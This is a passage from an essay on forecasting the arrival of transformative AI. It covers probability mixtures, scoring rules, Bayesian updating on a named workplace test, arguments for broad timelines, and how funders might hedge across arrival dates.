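Those long waits form the right tail. Almost 90% of the probability beyond year 35 comes from the third hypothesis, though its weight is only 15%. The two ends of the interval therefore depend on different beliefs. If someone finds the evidence from 2026 more convincing and changes the weights to 70%, 20% and 10%, the median falls to 4.2 years and the interval becomes 1.4 to 24 years. The early end moves by about three months and the late end by 11 years.

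Changing the weights can't correct a hypothesis whose dates are wrong. The mixture gives TED-AI only a 3% chance of arriving in 2027, and putting all the weight on current methods raises that to only 6%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers it a clear mistake not to give superintelligence a meaningful chance in 2027. Someone who agrees with him would need to shorten the first hypothesis's median or add a fourth hypothesis, in which AI is already speeding up its own development enough to matter. Shortening that median to 1.6 years while keeping the original weights raises the chance for 2027 to about 13%.

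Forecasters can also combine different methods or different people's forecasts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), each of the AI Futures Project's forecasters chose their own weights for combining the group's three methods of estimating when the automated coder will arrive. In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord thinks one could do a lot worse than mixing the forecasts that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil made in 2023. Both approaches work best if one method or forecast can be wrong without the others being wrong too. Three methods that all assume a smooth trend will give similar forecasts, and their mixture will be too narrow if the trend breaks. Splitting the forecast into scenarios for what might be true of the world makes it harder to overlook a break in the trend.

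### Leaving room for "never"

A lognormal distribution's cumulative probability approaches 100% over time, so the mixture gives no probability to TED-AI never arriving. TED-AI could fail to arrive if humanity dies out first, if a ban lasts forever, or if the milestone is impossible. A fundamental barrier to language models alone would not rule it out, since some other kind of AI might still reach the milestone.

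A forecaster can fix this by assigning some of the probability to "never". If 5 of the third hypothesis's 15 percentage points go to "never", the median stays at 6 years and the 90% point moves from 35 to 44 years. If "never" gets more than 10 points, the distribution has no 90% point, and the interval becomes "1.7 years to never".

Davidson gave impossibility a starting weight of 10% in his central estimate and 20% in his most sceptical one. He showed that how much this weight should rise with continued failure depends on the assumed chance of success in the first year. If that chance was 1/300, failure from 1956 to 2020 would raise a 20% weight only to 23%, because a hard project would probably have failed by then anyway. If it was 1/10, the weight would rise to 67%. Davidson thought that increase was implausibly large and took it as a reason to doubt such a high first-year chance.

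### Allowing for mistakes in the reasoning

All of these calculations could rest on a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of an event only if the expert's argument is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

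Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed. If it is flawed, the risk of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

The same arithmetic applies to confident forecasts about AI, such as Bouchard's figure of under 0.1% for human-like general intelligence by 2032. If he were 95% sure of his argument, and the chance were 20% if it failed, he should have said about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the possibility that his argument was wrong. Someone who is 99.9% sure of superintelligence by 2032 has the same problem.

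Ord and colleagues found that the correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities when an argument is very reliable, but the arguments behind AI forecasts are not that reliable. An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model leaves out something important, or its calculation contains a mistake. If the theory and the model each have an 80% chance of being good enough, and the calculation has a 95% chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 61% chance of being sound. The 95% may be too high, since a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of their statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

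The AI Futures Project has found such gaps in its own work. Until this summer, its model left out the time a company needs to retrain its AI after discovering a better algorithm. Adding that time made very fast progress less likely, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* warns that the model may have similar omissions. Brendan Halstead lowered the model's odds by close to the amounts this formula gives for someone who gives the model an 80% chance of being right and, if it is wrong, expects a 20% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and about 40% by January 2035.

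People also make their intervals too narrow when no model is involved. In psychologists' experiments, ranges that people are 90% sure of usually contain the right answer much less than 90% of the time. Forecasters can measure their own overconfidence and correct for it. Suppose someone's past 80% intervals contained only half of the outcomes. They would correct a lognormal forecast by multiplying σ by 1.9, because a bell curve's central 80% is 1.9 times as wide as its central 50%. The interval for the first hypothesis would then run from about 6 months to 16 years, instead of from 1.2 to 7.4 years.

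Three or four bad forecasts are too few to justify such a drastic correction. It becomes reasonable after ten forecasts if five or fewer of the outcomes fell inside the 80% intervals, since a forecaster with good intervals would have only a 3% chance of doing that badly.

### Updating on a named test

A forecaster should state in advance what evidence would change the forecast. Many critics think language models need a new way of learning on the job, so the forecaster might test whether, by the end of 2027, some AI system has spent six months in an unfamiliar office job and improved as much as a good new employee, as judged by managers who supervise both.

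Call it a barrier if current methods are not enough. This covers the second and third hypotheses, which together have a weight of 50%. The forecaster thinks a system has a 10% chance of passing if there is a barrier and a 70% chance if there isn't. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of a barrier after a pass:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 12.5%

After a failure it is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. The forecaster splits the new weight between the second and third hypotheses in the same proportions as before.

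| Result | Weights of the three hypotheses | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 50%, 35%, 15% | 6.0 years | 1.7 to 35 years |
| Pass | 87.5%, 8.75%, 3.75% | 3.4 years | 1.3 to 11 years |
| Failure | 25%, 52.5%, 22.5% | 9.8 years | 2.3 to 47 years |

For simplicity, the table ignores the year that passes during the test. A pass is stronger evidence than a failure because a pass is seven times as likely without a barrier as with one, while a failure is only three times as likely with a barrier as without one. Many systems might fail for reasons unrelated to a barrier, such as a badly built harness.

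A test's usefulness depends on the ratio between the chance that a model passes it if there is a barrier and the chance if there isn't. After 2026, proving another famous theorem would be a poor test. If a proof next year has a 95% chance with a barrier and a 99% chance without one, it should lower the probability of a barrier only from 50% to 49%. Passing two similar tests also shouldn't count twice, because a model that passes a test in one job would almost certainly pass in a nearly identical job, with or without a barrier.

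It helps to write down the 10% and the 70% before the result comes in, because almost any result looks predictable afterwards. A forecaster should also leave some probability for hypotheses not on the list. A result as surprising as METR's was to Lifland and colleagues is a reason to doubt the whole list as well as to reweight it.

The passage of time without TED-AI is also evidence. If four years pass without it, the weight on the current-methods hypothesis falls from 50% to 27%, because under that hypothesis TED-AI had a 66% chance of arriving by then. The new median is 7 years away, one year more than at the start, and the 80% interval has widened to between 0.8 and 44 years.

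More information can make a forecast less certain. In reply to a reader's question, the AI Futures Project said that a year of data should reduce the uncertainty on average, but could increase it if a later arrival came to seem more likely, because the probability would then spread over more distant years.

### Scoring the forecast

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero when that probability is 100%, and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

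The table compares three forecasters who divide the future into 0–4 years, 4–15 years, and 15 years or more, with "never" in the last group.

| Forecast | Probabilities | Score if 0–4 years | Score if 4–15 years | Score if 15+ years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident early | 90%, 8%, 2% | −0.1 | −2.5 | −3.9 |
| Confident late | 5%, 25%, 70% | −3.0 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| Mixture | 36%, 40%, 24% | −1.0 | −0.9 | −1.4 |

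The mixture's worst score is −1.4, compared with −3.9 and −3.0 for the others. That is a poor reason to choose it, because anyone can guarantee −1.1 without looking at any evidence by assigning each period a probability of one third.

The better reason comes from strictly proper scoring rules, under which forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probabilities they actually believe (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). The logarithmic score is one such rule. If someone has good grounds for 90%, 8% and 2%, stating those probabilities gives an expected score of −0.38, while stating the mixture gives −1.02. If the evidence supports the mixture, stating it gives −1.08, while the confident early forecast gives −1.99.

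Some sensible-looking rules reward forecasters for misstating their probabilities. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the right answer. Under this rule, a forecaster asked for the chance of rolling a six would score better on average by saying 5% than by giving the true figure of about 17%. Under the logarithmic score, saying 17% gives the best average score.

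Gneiting and Raftery say forecasters should aim to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and sharp if they concentrate probability on few outcomes. Someone who predicts Seattle's temperature on 4 July from past years alone will be well calibrated but won't be able to warn anybody about a heatwave, and Davidson's base rates have the same weakness.

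The logarithmic score also penalizes overconfidence more than caution, as *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) shows. If an event has an 80% chance, forecasting 90% lowers the average score by 0.044 points, while forecasting 70% lowers it by only 0.026. The penalty grows quickly near certainty. According to Metaculus, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 points if right and loses 2.3 if wrong. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) recommends the logarithmic score for problems such as planning hospital beds, where being too cautious is better than being too confident.

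Dividing time into periods makes small errors look large. The confident early forecaster would get very different scores for an arrival after 3.9 years and one after 4.1 years. The continuous ranked probability score avoids this by measuring how far the whole distribution lies from the outcome, so a forecast that misses by a month scores much better than one that misses by 20 years.

A question such as whether people will land on the Moon again before 2030 can be answered "yes" early, but "no" only at the deadline. If scoring stopped on the day of the landing, forecasters could cheat by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus prevents this by averaging each score over the question's full planned length, with zeros after an early answer. Comparisons of superintelligence forecasts need a similar rule, because otherwise people who said "soon" will get credit early while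 everyone else is still waiting.

A forecast of TED-AI can be scored only once, perhaps decades from now, so forecasters have to practise on questions that close sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who answered one-year questions. Half of the questions were about real-world effects such as company revenue and AI-enabled cyberattacks. A good score on such questions shows that when a forecaster gives events an 80% chance of happening within a year, about 80% of them happen. It is weaker evidence about their forecasts for 2050, because unforeseen obstacles have much more time to appear.

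### Stating the result

The final step is to publish enough of the distribution for others to use and score it. The table gives the example's probabilities by several dates, with and without 5 percentage points assigned to "never".

| TED-AI arrives by the end of | Original mixture | With 5% on "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 3% |
| 2028 | 14% | 14% |
| 2030 | 36% | 36% |
| 2035 | 63% | 63% |
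| 2040 | 74% | 74% |
| 2050 | 85% | 84% |
| 2100 | 97% | 93% |

In quantiles (the dates by which the probability reaches a given level), the same forecast is 10% by August 2028, 25% by late 2029, 50% by the end of 2032, 75% by mid-2041 and 90% by about 2061, or by 2071 if 5 percentage points go to "never". Quantiles show the width of a forecast well. Chances by fixed dates are easier to compare with other people's forecasts and to update, because a forecaster can track the figure for 2030 from one year to the next. People who have to plan often find it easiest to use the chance of reaching the milestone in each of several periods, such as presidential terms.

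A single year is a poor way to state a forecast as skewed as this one, which gives only about a 26% chance of arrival by the end of 2029, its most likely year. Ord says that forecasters may name a year as their median, while most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. When *AI 2027* came out, Astral Codex Ten suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with about a one in five chance that events would move at least that quickly. That probability would have been a clearer headline than the year.

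The published forecast should also include the definition of the milestone, the date of the forecast, whether it allows for a deliberate slowdown, and the weights. The weights let critics object to the 15% on a deep obstacle, or to its 40-year median, without rejecting the rest. A joint forecast for robots also needs the odds for each combination of outcomes. In the example, a complete statement might read: "As of December 2026, there is a 36% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2030, a 40% chance between 2031 and 2041, and a 24% chance that it comes later or never. A failed workplace test in 2027 would raise the chance that current methods are not enough from 50% to 75%."

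## When is a wide forecast justified, and how should people act on it?

The example forecast for TED-AI has an 80% interval from 2028 to about 2061. A forecaster might give an interval that wide because the evidence doesn't support a narrower one, or to avoid giving an answer. The interval also seems hard to act on, since someone who expects TED-AI in 2028 would plan very differently from someone who expects it in 2061.

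### Why disagreement is a reason for width

In his Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, mainly because well-informed people still disagree even though both sides have responded to the evidence. Before ChatGPT, a short timeline meant 10 to 20 years, and many people with long timelines now give that figure. To keep a narrow forecast, someone would have to believe that almost nobody who disagrees with them understands the question better. Ord adds that many of the well-informed people who disagree have wide forecasts themselves. Every leading forecast that Epoch AI compared in 2023 had an 80% interval of at least 50 years.

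Philosophers have studied the first part of this argument. They call two people epistemic peers if they are equally likely to be right about a question. According to Kelly (2006), the intuition that lasting disagreement between peers should make both less confident goes back to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a strong version of this view, in which peers should give each other's conclusions equal weight. Suppose two friends who are equally good at judging horse races disagree about which horse won. If one of them could reasonably be 70% sure of being right in every such disagreement, then after a hundred disagreements that friend could conclude that they were the better judge without having checked a single result, which Elga considers absurd. The argument fits superintelligence well because nobody has a result to check yet.

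However, forecasters aren't all equally reliable. King asks in *Disagreement* how often the people who disagree with us really are our peers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists things an outsider can use to compare experts, including their arguments, interests and track records. AI forecasters differ on all of these. For example, the heads of AI companies gain from sounding optimistic, and specialists did better than superforecasters on the AI questions that closed in 2025.

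These differences are a reason to weight forecasters unequally, but the combined forecast is usually still wide. If one forecaster gives a milestone a 70% chance by 2030 and another gives it 10%, weighting them equally gives 40%. Giving the first forecaster three times as much weight raises that to 55%, which is still far from certain.

Forecasters also draw on shared evidence. Suppose five people say 70% because they have all read METR's study of Anthropic, and a sixth says 10% because of data on ordinary work. Averaging the six forecasts gives 60%, but weighting the two bodies of evidence equally gives 40%. Kelly similarly objects that someone who has already weighed the evidence would count it twice by adding the opinions of others who weighed the same evidence. That seems right, but their opinions can still show that one has misread it. Ord's argument is therefore strongest for people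 who can't judge the technical case themselves, and weaker for a specialist with good evidence that others lack.

### When does width become evasion?

A wide forecast has some content, despite complaints that it has none, because it can contradict more confident forecasts. Ord partly invites these complaints, since he thinks a policymaker could fairly sum up such a forecast as having no idea when AI will transform the world. But his forecast gives transformative AI about a 10% chance by early 2029 and 20% within five years. That conflicts with Dario Amodei's statement in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030. It also conflicts with Marcus, who wrote in November 2025 that general intelligence was not coming in Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

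Critics also say that wide forecasts average competing views without weighing the arguments. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* gives an example in which two friends calculate each person's share of a restaurant bill and get $43 and $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic, they should think the two answers about equally likely, rather than settle on $44, which neither calculation supports. Similarly, someone torn between forecasts of 2028 and 2045 should keep both possibilities and weight each by the strength of the arguments for it.

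Equal weight doesn't require taking every answer seriously. Elga considers a friend who says that each person's share of a modest dinner is $280. You can reasonably trust your own answer of $28, because most people would have agreed beforehand that such an absurd answer is probably a mistake. But this reasoning holds only if the friend doesn't find $28 equally absurd. Many people at each end of the AI debate find the other end's view absurd, so the apparent absurdity of a view is, by itself, poor evidence that it's wrong.

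A wide forecast can still do badly against a rival, which is a reply to the more serious complaint that the forecaster never has to admit an error because almost any date falls inside the interval. The example forecast gives TED-AI a 3% chance of arriving in 2027, while the most cautious of Lifland and colleagues gives it 35% before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development. If TED-AI arrives in 2027, the result will favour the cautious forecast by about 12 to 1. If it doesn't, and nobody has slowed development, the result will favour the example by only about 1.5 to 1. The forecaster should therefore say now that the wide forecast could lose badly next year.

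A wide forecast is evasive when the forecaster won't give odds, won't call anything unlikely, or responds to all news by saying that the future is uncertain. A good forecast must also be open to revision in either direction. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier, a few months after moving them later, and reminded readers that it had promised to update in both directions.

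### Is the evidence of late 2026 strong enough to narrow it?

Ord wrote his essay before METR's study of Anthropic, and some people now think broad timelines are no longer justified. The study led Lifland and colleagues to bring their SAR forecasts forward to 2027, and they then called for the industry to pause or substantially slow down. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

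Others think people have read too much into it. Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should get shorter but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Naam argues that companies' data on real tasks point to much slower progress. According to Infobae, METR itself warned that its index might exaggerate the improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check.

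Even if METR is right, its finding supports moving a forecast earlier more than it supports narrowing it. Suppose that TED-AI was between 2 and 20 years away at the old pace. If progress is now twice as fast, the range becomes 1 to 10 years, and the late date is still ten times as far away as the early one. METR's estimates of the speed-up span 1.3 to 3 times, which widens the range to between 8 months and 15 years, because the speed is now uncertain as well as the amount of work remaining.

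This calculation assumes that the pace stays constant from now on. If each model speeds up work on the next, as Lifland and colleagues expect, the late dates would come much sooner. A forecaster would have good reason to narrow the range if Anthropic's pace kept rising through 2027 and success on ordinary tasks began to grow as fast as benchmark scores. For now, the evidence supports a narrower forecast for an SAR than for TED-AI, and hardly narrows the forecast for robots.

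### Acting without knowing the date

One of Ord's two warnings about how people misuse uncertainty is against picking whichever credible date they like. He imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as if it won't, because the experts also think it may not. Ord expects many government ministers to treat AI this way.

He also warns against waiting until the experts agree. They probably won't agree until the changes are under way, and by then governments will have only blunt and hurried measures left. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* explains why waiting isn't neutral. A doctor who can't tell whether surgery or medication is better can suspend judgement, but her patient goes without surgery while she does.

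People can reasonably wait for a signal before making some decisions, as long as they prepare beforehand. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic planned to make its AI harder to steal and to monitor everything that happened in its AI development by the time it crossed its threshold for acceleration. Such a plan works only if someone measures the signal accurately and early enough, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's August report suggests that a company's own measurement may not be enough.

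Ord also recommends hedging, or preparing for an early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would justify. The world would be least prepared if AI came soon, so the same work could do more good then. He thinks governments and universities do far too little of this. He suspects, but isn't sure, that people who already work on AI safety have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date.

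A later arrival would make plans that depend on today's politicians and companies less useful. By 2035, the United States will be two presidential terms past the current one, other companies may lead the field, and American export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own. Ord also advises against compromising one's values to please whoever is in charge now.

One person doesn't have to prepare for all these dates. An engineer at an AI company can work on monitoring next year's models while a student trains for a career that starts in 2032. Mowshowitz writes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year. This is good advice for a government or a large funder, but too demanding for most individuals. Funders and career advisers can look at what everyone is working on and find the dates that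 too few people are preparing for.

### Projects that take years to pay off

Ord once thought that AI was too close for another book to be worth writing. He now estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. With a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that in about half of cases where someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, they should still choose it after allowing for AI timelines.

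He has seen slow projects grow in his own career. He and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate more of their income, and over 10,000 people have since joined. He first heard of AI governance ten years ago from Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found the field. Hundreds of people now work in it.

The discount depends heavily on the forecast. The example forecast gives TED-AI a 44% chance of arriving within five years, so a five-year project that is useful only if it finishes before TED-AI arrives keeps 56% of its expected value. To match a project with immediate benefits, it would have to be about 1.8 times as valuable before the discount, compared with 1.25 times under Ord's odds.

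Planning for the median date would miss this trade-off. Suppose a funder has 100 people to assign and uses the example forecast, in which TED-AI has a 36% chance of arriving within four years and a median arrival time of six years. The funder can assign people to quick work, such as fitting monitoring tools to current models, which helps only if TED-AI arrives within four years, or to slow work, such as training new researchers, which helps only if it arrives later. Assigning all 100 people to one kind of work produces 100 points of benefit. Each kind has diminishing returns, so four times as many people produce twice the benefit.

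A funder who planned for the median would put everyone on slow work. The table's middle column gives the average benefit. The last column assumes that quick work also helps later, with each person on it counting as half a person on slow work.

| People on quick work / slow work | Average benefit if quick work doesn't transfer | Average benefit if half of it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 100 | 64 | 64 |
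| 24 / 76 | 73 | 78 |
| 50 / 50 | 71 | 81 |
| 78 / 22 | 62 | 82 |
| 100 / 0 | 36 | 81 |

Without any transfer, the best plan puts 24 people on quick work, even though an early arrival is less likely. If success in an early arrival also counted double, because the world would be less prepared, the best number would rise to 56, which is an example of what Ord means by hedging.

The last column is relevant to an objection some readers made to Ord. They accept broad timelines but think most people should still focus on early arrival. They argue that a world much like today's is easier to plan for, that an early arrival is more dangerous, and that work aimed at it stays useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at a late arrival helps less if AI comes early. One of these readers gives full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five.

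In the example, a transfer of one half raises the best number on quick work from 24 to 78, so the objection is strong if the work does transfer. How much transfers probably varies by type of work. Methods for monitoring one model may well help with the next, but a campaign built around the current president may be worthless in 2035. Work can also do harm later, as when safety-minded people help a company build stronger AI because they think there is no time for anything else. An even split is a good choice for a funder who doesn't know how much will transfer, since it comes within three points of the best plan in both columns.

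### What happens when forecasters name a year

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wanted *AI 2027* to be concrete because claims about the future are often frustratingly vague. *AI 2027* describes events almost month by month and has a year in its title. According to Ord, that year came from an older median forecast of Kokotajlo's.

The scenario reached people a probability distribution probably never would have. Vice President JD Vance seemed to refer to it in an interview that May, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. But many readers took the year as a prediction, and in November a note was added to the scenario to correct this.

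That month, Marcus announced that the scenario had "officially been postponed". He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been misled. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that a "doom timeline" had been delayed. Ten months later, Kokotajlo's group announced that the intelligence explosion looked likely to happen in 2027 after all.

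People who read only the headlines saw an event scheduled, postponed and then rescheduled. The forecasters' probabilities had changed a good deal but were never close to 0% or 100%. Ord had worried that if 2027 passed quietly, the public would dismiss both the forecasters and the wider community that worries about AI. The November headline makes that dismissal more likely, because it puts the explosion in 2027 while the text below it gives only a 35–65% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028.

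A detailed scenario can still be useful, just as an evacuation drill is useful in a town that may never flood. Ord suggests saying in conversation that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.
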